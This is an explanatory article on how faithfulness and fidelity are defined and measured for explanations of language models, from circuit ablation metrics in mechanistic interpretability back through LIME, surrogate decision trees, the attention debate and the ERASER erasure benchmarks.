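# How faithfulness is defined for circuit explanations of language models

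## Circuits, ablation and the question of a faithful explanation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Much of their work on language models consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim is responsible for the model's behaviour on a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. A proposed circuit is therefore an explanation of that behaviour, and it is faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Researchers have devised several scores for faithfulness. To compute most of them, they disable everything outside the circuit, run what remains on the task, and compare the result with the intact model's output.

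### A transformer as a graph

These models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The embeddings pass through a series of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. At the end, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

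Heads and MLP layers pass on their results by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total, known as the residual stream, as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They also show that the heads within a layer are independent of each other. The usual implementation joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, but if one cuts that matrix into a block for each head, the product equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. For a layer with twelve heads, the update is

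x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x) + m,

where x is the residual stream on entering the layer, each h is the output of a head and m is the output of the MLP layer.

A head in the ninth layer therefore takes as its input a sum that still includes the output of a head in the second layer, so the two are directly connected despite the six layers between them. Researchers can thus draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every component in a later layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers as nodes. The last MLP layer alone has 156 incoming edges, of which one comes from the embedding, 144 from the heads and 11 from the earlier MLP layers. *Towards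 Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of about 32,000 edges for the model, counting separately the three inputs (query, key and value) that determine where a head attends and what it copies.

Researchers can represent the same architecture as a fine graph, with individual neurons as nodes, or as a coarse one, with whole layers as nodes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used one node for each combination of attention head and token position, and let the MLP layers run as usual throughout.

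A circuit is a subgraph of the chosen graph, usually a small one. For a task that involves comparing years, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Everything in the graph outside the circuit is its complement. Definitions of a circuit differ. Wang and colleagues define it as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. An experiment can establish directly whether a subgraph meets the operational definition, but calling the subgraph responsible for the behaviour is a stronger claim that needs an argument as well as the experiment.

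### The indirect object identification task

The standard example in this field is indirect object identification, or IOI. A sentence introduces two people, one of them then gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

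A prompt like this, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, is called the clean prompt. Most experiments pair it with a corrupted prompt, a similar one that differs in the information that matters for the task. Miller and colleagues pair the sentence about John and Mary with "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so no name can be ruled out and there is no single right answer.

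The choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find, because replacing signals from one prompt with signals from another reveals only the components whose output differs between the two. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several options for IOI. If the second clause begins with Mary instead of John, the names and their order stay the same while the answer flips, and the experiment traces both the value and the position of the indirect object. If the researcher also swaps the names in the first clause, the answer flips but its position does not, so the experiment traces only the value. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing all the names, as in the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi, to find and confirm every relevant component. Even then, the experiment would miss a component that detects only that a person's name should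 come next, because that component would behave much the same on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the findings hold only for the prompts used, not for the model's behaviour elsewhere.

### One test from start to finish

Researchers often look for a candidate circuit by testing one component at a time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum, but restores the output of a single component to the value it had on the clean prompt. If the model now answers "Paris", that component is probably important for the answer. To test a finished circuit, the researcher instead replaces many signals at once and checks whether the behaviour remains.

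To test a candidate circuit made up of edges on the pair of IOI prompts above, the researcher runs the model three times. The first run uses the intact model on the clean prompt, and "Mary" should score well above "John" in the output. In the second run, the model receives the corrupted prompt, and the researcher stores the value that each component produces. The third run uses the clean prompt again, but the researcher substitutes the stored values on every edge outside the circuit. Edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source components compute during this third run, so information about John and Mary can reach the output only through the circuit. The researcher then compares the scores for the two names with those from the first run. If "Mary" leads by about as much as before, the circuit has reproduced the behaviour on this prompt. The researcher repeats the procedure on many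 other pairs and averages the results.

Replacing an internal signal in this way, so that it no longer carries its usual information, is ablation. Miller and colleagues write the output of the third run as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every a outside C,

where M is the model, x the clean prompt, C the circuit, a an internal signal and ã its replacement. The "do" is standard notation in causal inference for a value that the experimenter sets by force.

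A circuit can also be a set of nodes, in which case the researcher ablates whole components. Suppose, for example, that at one place in the residual stream the embedding contributes 1, head A contributes 4 and head B contributes −2, so that later components receive the sum, 3. On the corrupted prompt, head A would have contributed 1. Ablating node A changes the sum to 0 for all later components. Ablating only the edge from A to a later head C changes the sum to 0 for C, while the others still receive A's original contribution. Edge ablation is more specific, but it is harder to implement and takes more computation.

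A researcher can also run the test in the opposite direction, starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring the clean values inside the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that the signal from the clean prompt can then leave the circuit's components along edges that do not belong to the circuit, whereas ablating the complement during a clean run blocks these routes.

### Three kinds of replacement value

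The third run above used resample ablation, which replaces a signal with its value on another prompt. Many papers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. The main alternatives are zero ablation, which replaces the signal with zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. In the example, head A contributes 4 on the clean prompt. Suppose it contributes 1, 2 and 3 on three reference prompts, the first of which is the clean prompt's corrupted partner. The replacement value is then 0 under zero ablation, 2 under mean ablation and 1 under resample ablation, so the later components receive −1, 1 or 0, respectively, instead of 3.

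Zero ablation removes a head's entire contribution, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the head's average output as a fixed offset. They also found the results noisy. Mean ablation removes what varies across a set of reference prompts and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name at all. What it removes therefore depends on the choice of reference prompts. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, the mean would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, because this is true of all of them. They instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

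An average can also be a value that the component never produces. Rai and colleagues describe a component whose outputs lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, where no output falls. Resample ablation avoids this problem because the replacement is always a value that the component produced on some real prompt. The choice among the three methods can change a circuit's score considerably.

### Comparing two outputs

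The simplest comparison for a task like IOI uses the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. If the intact model gives "Mary" 15.0 and "John" 11.5, the logit difference is 3.5. If the ablated run gives 14.0 and 11.0, the difference is 3.0, so the circuit has kept most of the gap. Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Their IOI circuit came within 0.46 of that average.

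Zhang and Nanda normalize the logit difference when they measure the effect of restoring a single component. They subtract its value in the corrupted run from its value in the patched run, then divide by the difference between the clean and corrupted values. For example, if the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" on the clean prompt and 4 lower on the corrupted one, a patch that makes it 2 higher has an effect of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. An effect of 1 would mean full restoration, and 0 would mean no effect.

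Because the logit difference involves only two tokens, it leaves out whatever raises or lowers both of them equally. This is often an advantage, as it screens out components that promote names in general. It also means that the rest of the prediction can change without any effect on the measure. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole distribution over next tokens. For a distribution P from the full model and Q from the ablated run, it is

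KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)),

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Conmy and colleagues compute it for each pair of prompts and take the average.

In a hypothetical example with a three-word vocabulary, the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.05 and "the" 0.45, while the ablated run gives them 0.30, 0.03 and 0.67. "Mary" is ten times as probable as "John" in both, so the logit difference is the same, about 2.3, and the circuit is perfectly faithful by that measure. The KL divergence, however, is about 0.10 (with natural logarithms), because the ablated run moves 0.22 of the probability from the two names to "the".

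### Outputs and the process behind them

A circuit's faithfulness score compares the full model's output with its output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness in the general sense concerns the process that led to the output. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this distinction. They want explanations that reflect the model's underlying reasoning process, but they measure fidelity, the similarity between the ablated and full models' outputs.

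The distinction matters because even IOI can be solved in more than one way. A system could strike out the name that occurs twice. Or it could look up the most recent name and return the other name from the first clause, without checking for repetition. The two rules give the same answer on every prompt of the John and Mary type, so an observer could not tell from those answers which rule the system used.

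Testing a circuit gives a researcher more evidence than the model's answers alone, because the circuit consists of the model's own trained components and the researcher has intervened on signals inside the model. Still, the test measures an output, and most of the model is held at artificial values while that output is produced. If the output matches the intact model's, how far does that support the claim that the intact model reached its answer through the circuit, and by the steps that researchers attribute to it?

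## Faithfulness and fidelity in explanation research up to 2020

Before anyone looked for circuits in language models, researchers were already asking how well explanations match the models they explain. They built simpler, readable accounts of classifiers whose workings nobody could follow, and they called the match between account and classifier "faithfulness" or "fidelity". Sometimes they meant a match between outputs, and sometimes a match between the processes that produced the outputs.

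### A term from mathematical logic

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about explanations in natural language processing (NLP), traces the phrase "faithful interpretability" to the essay collection *Harvey Friedman's research on the foundations of mathematics* (Harrington et al., 1985). In mathematical logic, interpretability is a relation between formal theories. *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (Visser, 2018) gives the usual definition. An interpretation of a theory U in a theory V is a translation of U's language into V's such that V proves the translation of every theorem of U. The interpretation is faithful if, in addition, V proves the translation of a sentence only when U proves the sentence.

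For example, the axioms for commutative groups prove everything that the axioms for groups prove, so a translation that leaves every sentence unchanged interprets the general theory in the commutative one. This interpretation is not faithful, because the commutative theory also proves xy = yx, which the general theory does not. Friedman's theorem, as Visser reports it, applies to consistent theories that have finitely many axioms and can encode sequences of their own objects. If such a theory interprets another theory whose theorems a computer could list, it also interprets that theory faithfully.

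In logic, the term therefore has an exact meaning, but it concerns which sentences the two theories prove, not whether the proofs are similar. No comparable definition existed for explanations of classifiers, so the researchers who later used the word in machine learning had to supply their own.

### Local fidelity in LIME

Jacovi and Goldberg credit *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) with reinforcing the term. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that explains a single prediction of any classifier. They accept that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They ask instead for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match how the model behaves near the input being explained.

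To explain why a classifier gave a document a certain label, LIME deletes words at random to produce thousands of variants and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum over a handful of words, to the classifier's answers, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original document. Formally, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)],

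where f is the classifier, G is a family of simple models, πₓ measures closeness to x, and Ω(g) measures the complexity of g, for instance the number of words it uses. The term L measures how unfaithful g is to f near x. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is a variant of the document and z′ is the list of words still present in it.

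For example, a variant with one word missing might have a weight of 0.8. If the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9 and the simple model gives 0.8, the variant adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the loss. A variant with most of its words missing might have a weight of 0.1. If the classifier gives it 0.2 and the simple model gives 0.6, it adds 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016, whereas the same error on the first variant would add 0.128. The explanation can therefore be badly wrong about distant documents with little effect on the loss. The formula compares only outputs, so a simple model that reproduces the classifier's answers near x has a loss of zero, whatever the classifier does internally.

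Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on two kinds of transparent classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees. They trained these to label product reviews, using at most ten features for any one review. They could see which words the classifiers used and measure what share of them an explanation recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% for both classifiers on both datasets. A rival method, which removed one word after another until the prediction changed, did much worse on the decision trees, because changing a single feature often left a tree's prediction unchanged. The recovery test measures how well an explanation identifies the inputs a classifier relies on, so it comes closer to measuring the classifier's process than the loss does. The paper thus uses "faithfulness" to mean both closeness of outputs and recovery of the features in use.

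### Fidelity as imitation

In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) define fidelity as how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black-box predictor. They calculate it the same way as accuracy, but use the black box's outputs as the target instead of the true answers. The interpretable model is often a decision tree, a series of tests on features of the input that ends in a label. Because people can read a tree from top to bottom, researchers use trees as surrogates for models that nobody can read.

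A bank, for example, might use an opaque classifier to accept or refuse loan applications. An analyst trains a small decision tree to reproduce the classifier's decisions, then runs both on 1,000 further applications. If they give the same decision on 900 of them, the tree's fidelity is 0.90. Accuracy instead measures how often each makes the right decision. Suppose both are right on 790 of those 900 and wrong on the other 110, and that on the remaining 100 the classifier is right 60 times and the tree 40 times. The classifier's accuracy is then 0.85 and the tree's is 0.83. The 110 shared mistakes rightly count towards the tree's fidelity, since the tree is meant to show what the classifier does.

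*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which applies the idea to language models of the BERT family, gives the formula for a yes-or-no classifier t, an explanation h and a set of examples E:

Fid(h, t) = (number of examples in E on which h and t agree) / (number of examples in E).

The score depends on both the explanation and the set of examples. A tree that fails only on self-employed applicants will have a fidelity near 1 on a set that contains few of them. A second version in the same work, probabilistic fidelity, weights examples by a probability distribution instead of simply counting them, so common cases can count for more than rare ones.

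Text classifiers are hard to imitate this closely with explanations short enough to read. In *Explaining Black-box Models for Biomedical Text Classification* (2020), LIME's explanations of BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, had a fidelity of 0.849 on one of three datasets, so they failed to reproduce about 15% of the model's labels. A greedy method had a fidelity of 0.670 on the same dataset, where BioBERT's accuracy was 0.917.

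Researchers have never settled on the definition of fidelity that Guidotti and colleagues gave. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) uses fidelity for the imitation of outputs and faithfulness for a test that deletes the features an explanation marks as important. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) defines one kind of fidelity for models whose weights give the importance of each feature, and another, based on predictions, for neural networks. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) defines fidelity as the distance between an explanation and the true explanation, but acknowledges that the true explanation is not available for a black box, so any score must rely on a proxy. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as alignment with the model's internal workings, while *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) returns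 to the approximation of predictions. Miller and colleagues apply the word to circuits in the output sense. Readers therefore have to check what researchers compared when they report a high fidelity score.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that many papers confuse faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if developers add a text generator to a classifier and train it on explanations that people wrote, the generator will learn to produce the kind of reasons people give, but nothing in this training ties those reasons to what the classifier did.

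An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how an explanation that gives an unconvincing reason can help users recognize a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. LIME attributed one of the classifier's mistakes to the snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

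Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation cited previous convictions when the model had relied on the defendant's neighbourhood, the judge would have no reason to object. They say that such an explanation may be the worst possible outcome because it has legal consequences.

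They draw up guidelines to keep plausibility out of the evaluation of faithfulness. Researchers should say which of the two they are measuring. They should not ask people to judge the quality of an explanation, since people who already understood the model would not need one. Such judgements measure plausibility. Researchers also should not score explanations against human-provided gold labels, because these reflect people's beliefs about what the model ought to do, and an explanation of a wrong prediction has to be as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

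Jacovi and Goldberg also reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their example, a system displays a heat-map that colours the input words by supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking heat-maps, and their decisions would improve, even though every heat-map would misdescribe the model's reasoning.

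The last guideline concerns models that their designers call inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs the same tests as explanations produced after training. They cite attention, which researchers presented as a built-in explanation until others began to doubt it.

Their argument against human judgement is strong for opaque models, but some models can be inspected directly. Ribeiro and colleagues limited a classifier to ten features, so they could see which features it used without asking annotators what it should have used. *Evaluating Explainability* lists this approach as the White Box Check. The check can expose a bad explanation method, but a good result is harder to generalize, because a method that recovers ten features from a small decision tree may still fail on a neural network with millions of parameters.

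### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers had no standard definition of faithfulness, so they had tested it by whatever properties they thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests. They state the assumptions so that others can examine them, without claiming that they are true.

The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. By Corollary 1.1, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. By Corollary 1.2, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to decisions that differ from those of the model it explains. Fidelity applies Corollary 1.2 directly when the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree. When the explanation is not a model, researchers can use forward simulation, in which they show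 people the input and the explanation, ask them to guess the model's decision, and count how often they are right.

The Prediction Assumption applies the same idea to a single model. It holds that the model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Its corollary is that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. One test adds a constant to every input value and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Such tests are difficult to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts, and replacing a word may change the meaning.

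The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent. This implies that heat-maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Researchers test a heat-map by erasing words from the input. The model's decision should change if the heat-map marks those words as important, and stay the same if it marks them as unimportant. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are formal versions of these erasure tests. Independence often fails in ordinary language. In "not bad", for example, each word's contribution depends on the other.

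### What equal outputs can support

The Model Assumption combines two claims of very different strength. One is that models with the same reasoning process make the same predictions. This is hard to deny if the process includes everything that determines the output, and Corollary 1.2 requires only this claim. If a tree and a classifier give different decisions on the same application, they cannot have processed it in the same way.

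But the same predictions do not always imply the same reasoning process, as the two rules for the John and Mary prompts show. Testing on more inputs does not always reveal the difference. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time gives the same result, for every n, as a program that computes n(n + 1)/2. Later work on circuits has also found different mechanisms that produce matching outputs.

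High fidelity thus supports an explanation only as far as the converse holds for the models and inputs in question. It is still evidence, because each input on which the explanation and the model agree rules out rival explanations that give a different answer for that input. A varied set of inputs rules out more rivals than a uniform one, but fidelity cannot distinguish between the explanations that remain.

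Corollary 1.1 also depends on the converse, and it can classify a correct explanation method as unfaithful. A perfect method would describe one of the two programs as a series of additions and the other as a formula. Under the corollary, that method is unfaithful because it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions.

Refutation is also less clear when an explanation is only an approximation. Suppose the bank's classifier refuses applicants whose debts exceed half their income, except for existing customers. The analyst's tree tests for debt but omits the exception, which is why it differs from the classifier in 10% of cases. A second tree uses a credit agency's score, which the classifier never receives, and agrees with the classifier on 95% of applications because the score happens to correlate with its decisions. Both trees are unfaithful by Corollary 1.2, since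 each makes some decisions that differ from the classifier's. Ranking them by fidelity would favour the second, although only the first contains any part of the classifier's rule.

### The attention dispute

NLP researchers debated these issues in work on attention. An attention mechanism assigns each word a weight, and the model uses these weights, which add up to 1, to average information from the words. It was natural to display the weights as a heat map and read them as showing which words the model relied on.

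A small example shows why this reading is open to challenge. Suppose a review contains the words "dull", "tedious" and "film", where "dull" and "tedious" each have a value of 2 towards a negative label and "film" has a value of 0. If attention gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the negative score is 1.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.8. Swapping the weights on "dull" and "tedious" leaves the score at 1.8 but changes the word that a heat-map presents as the reason for the decision from "dull" to "tedious".

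According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace tried in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) to produce different explanations of similar decisions for individual inputs. This argument relies on the Prediction Assumption. If two quite different heat-maps are compatible with the same decision on the same input, the heat-map does not identify the model's reasoning. Still, a model that gave "dull" a weight of 0.8 did take most of its evidence from "dull". The alternative weights show that it could have reached the same score in another way. Whether they refute the heat-map depends on whether an explanation should describe what the model did or what the decision required. Also, weights found separately for each input need not be weights that any single trained model would produce.

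In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter criticized Jain and Wallace and relied more heavily on the Model Assumption than they had. They compared whole models, using adversarial training to obtain ones that could mimic the original model's predictions while giving different explanations. Under Corollary 1.1, this is evidence against attention being a faithful method. But Jacovi and Goldberg note that Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the Model Assumption to show that some explanations carry useful information about a model's behaviour.

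The comparison between models has the same weakness as Corollary 1.1. Two models with matching predictions and different heat-maps may compute their answers in the same way, in which case at least one heat-map is misleading, or in different ways, in which case both could be accurate. Training a model to use different attention weights may change how it computes its answers. Researchers need evidence about the models' internal computations to tell which is the case, because the predictions are the same by design.

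### A graded notion

Both sides of this exchange argued by counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg see the same pattern across the field. Researchers treated faithfulness as a property that a method either has or lacks, then found a case where the method failed. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because almost any method will fail. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it will differ from that reasoning on some inputs.

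This argument does not prove its conclusion, because a network may contain redundant parts that a shorter description could leave out without error. The conclusion is still a reasonable prediction about explanations short enough for people to read, and Jacovi and Goldberg compare strictly faithful interpretation to a "unicorn".

Jacovi and Goldberg want criteria for deciding when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. One option is to measure the degree of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, since a method might work for the sentiment of film reviews and fail for question answering. Another is to measure it for regions of the input space, or even for single inputs, so that a user could rely on an explanation in one case without trusting the method everywhere. LIME's local fidelity is an early example of this second option. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal definition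 to future work.

Their proposal allows for useful but imperfect explanations, though a scale also needs a quantity to measure. The share of matching outputs is the easiest to obtain, but the two loan trees show how it can mislead. A graded score based on outputs still measures fidelity, so a higher score need not mean that the explanation is closer to the model's reasoning.

### Faithfulness as causal attribution

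Later in 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They studied models in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor makes the decision from only those words. Researchers accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

The selector could defeat the purpose of this arrangement by choosing the label itself, then highlighting words near the beginning of the text for one label and near the end for the other. The predictor could then infer the label from the highlight's position and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test for such signals, they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from the highlighted positions alone. For one of the methods they tested, the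 classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news articles, where chance is 25%. They acknowledge that the predictor may not have used the pattern, but nothing prevents it from doing so.

A highlight can mislead even when the selector and predictor share no code. In their example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, then passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight correctly shows which word the predictor used, but it omits "Iran", the word that led to the selector's classification.

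Jacovi and Goldberg now define a method as faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision process, so a faithful explanation represents the causal chain that led to the decision. They add a second requirement, aligned faithfulness, which is that the chain must also behave as people expect when they see the explanation. A Trojan explanation can be faithful, since the selector chose the words and the predictor received nothing else. It is misaligned because a reader assumes that the meaning of the words mattered. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that only an interpretation can be aligned, as the evidence beneath it has no meaning of its own. For example, an attention weight of 0.8 is evidence, and "the model relied on this word" is an interpretation of it.

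The causal definition gives a different explanation for the attention dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that doubts about heat-maps were a natural result, because researchers had never specified a causal chain in which the heat-map played a part in the decision. Under this definition, matching outputs are not enough to show faithfulness, because two different causal chains can end in the same output. But an accurate causal chain can still omit finer detail. In the Iran example, "The selector chose these words and the predictor used them" is true but leaves out how the selector chose.

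They propose reversing the order of the steps. The predictor first decides on the full text, and the selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same decision when it sees only those words. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, though not that they include everything the predictor used. In one example, a model classified a news story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model would have given the correct label. Restoring any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought the error back. Anyone can check such a claim by rerunning the model on the altered text.

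## Erasure tests in NLP: sufficiency and comprehensiveness

NLP researchers had long tested explanations by erasing words, but they used different datasets and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) offered a shared benchmark and two formulas for erasure tests. The name stands for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning, where a rationale is a piece of the input that supports the output.

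### Two drops in probability

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and an explanation marks a few words as the reason. The researcher runs the classifier twice more, once on the review without the marked words and once on the marked words alone. DeYoung and colleagues subtract each result from the original probability:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

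sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the full text, r is the rationale, x \ r is the text without the rationale, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to j, the class it predicted for the full text. If that probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the rationale, and 0.85 with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the probability dropped sharply when the rationale was removed. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because the rationale alone was then nearly enough to reproduce the prediction.

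An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and the explanation marks only "superb", the probability of the predicted class might be 0.90 for the full review, 0.88 with "superb" alone and 0.86 without it. Sufficiency is then an excellent 0.02, but comprehensiveness is only 0.04, because "wonderful" is enough to sustain the prediction. In a review that calls a film "not bad", deleting "not" might cut the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, while keeping only "not" might give 0.40. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80, but sufficiency is a poor 0.50, because "not" supports the prediction only in combination with "bad". Jacovi and Goldberg's Linearity Assumption excludes such combinations because it treats each word's contribution as independent.

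Length matters too. An explanation that marked the entire review would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, and no other explanation could remove more evidence. The scores are therefore comparable only between explanations of similar length. Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a few words, so DeYoung and colleagues need a cut-off. They either take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or erase the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the drops:

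average comprehensiveness = (1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ rₖ)ⱼ], for k = 0 to |B|,

where B is the set of five levels, rₖ is everything erased up to level k, and k = 0 is the unaltered text. If the five drops are 0.06, 0.18, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.60, the average is 1.62 / 6 = 0.27. They average sufficiency in the same way.

### Results on seven datasets

ERASER contains seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. The average input length ranges from 16 tokens for sentence pairs to 4,761 for reports of clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues score agreement with the human marks separately from faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

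They compared three sources of importance scores: attention weights, gradients (how quickly the output changes as a word's embedding changes) and LIME. They also assigned scores at random as a baseline. The table gives the averaged results for film reviews and for e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The agreement score is higher when the words that people marked receive higher importance scores.

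| Dataset | Importance scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | Gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
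| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. Attention agreed best with the human marks on five of them, but its comprehensiveness was often close to that of random scores, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was worse than random. DeYoung and colleagues take this as further evidence that attention can give plausible but unfaithful explanations. The sufficiency values on e-SNLI are high partly because 10% of a 16-token input is only one or two words.

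LIME's success calls for some caution, because LIME and the benchmark both work by deleting words. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, argues that erasure tests in general implicitly treat another explanation method, one based on altering the input, as the ground truth. Under certain constraints, the averaged score even reduces to leaving out one word at a time. A method that works by deletion therefore has an advantage that may have little to do with how well it describes the model's reasoning.

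DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two formulas to models that first select a snippet and then predict from it alone. They considered these models faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg later questioned this assumption with their Trojan explanations. DeYoung and colleagues also said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they declined to treat any one of their metrics as the most important.

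### Importance or strangeness

A review with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the classifier's confidence drops, the missing words may have been important, or the classifier may be behaving erratically because the input is unusual.

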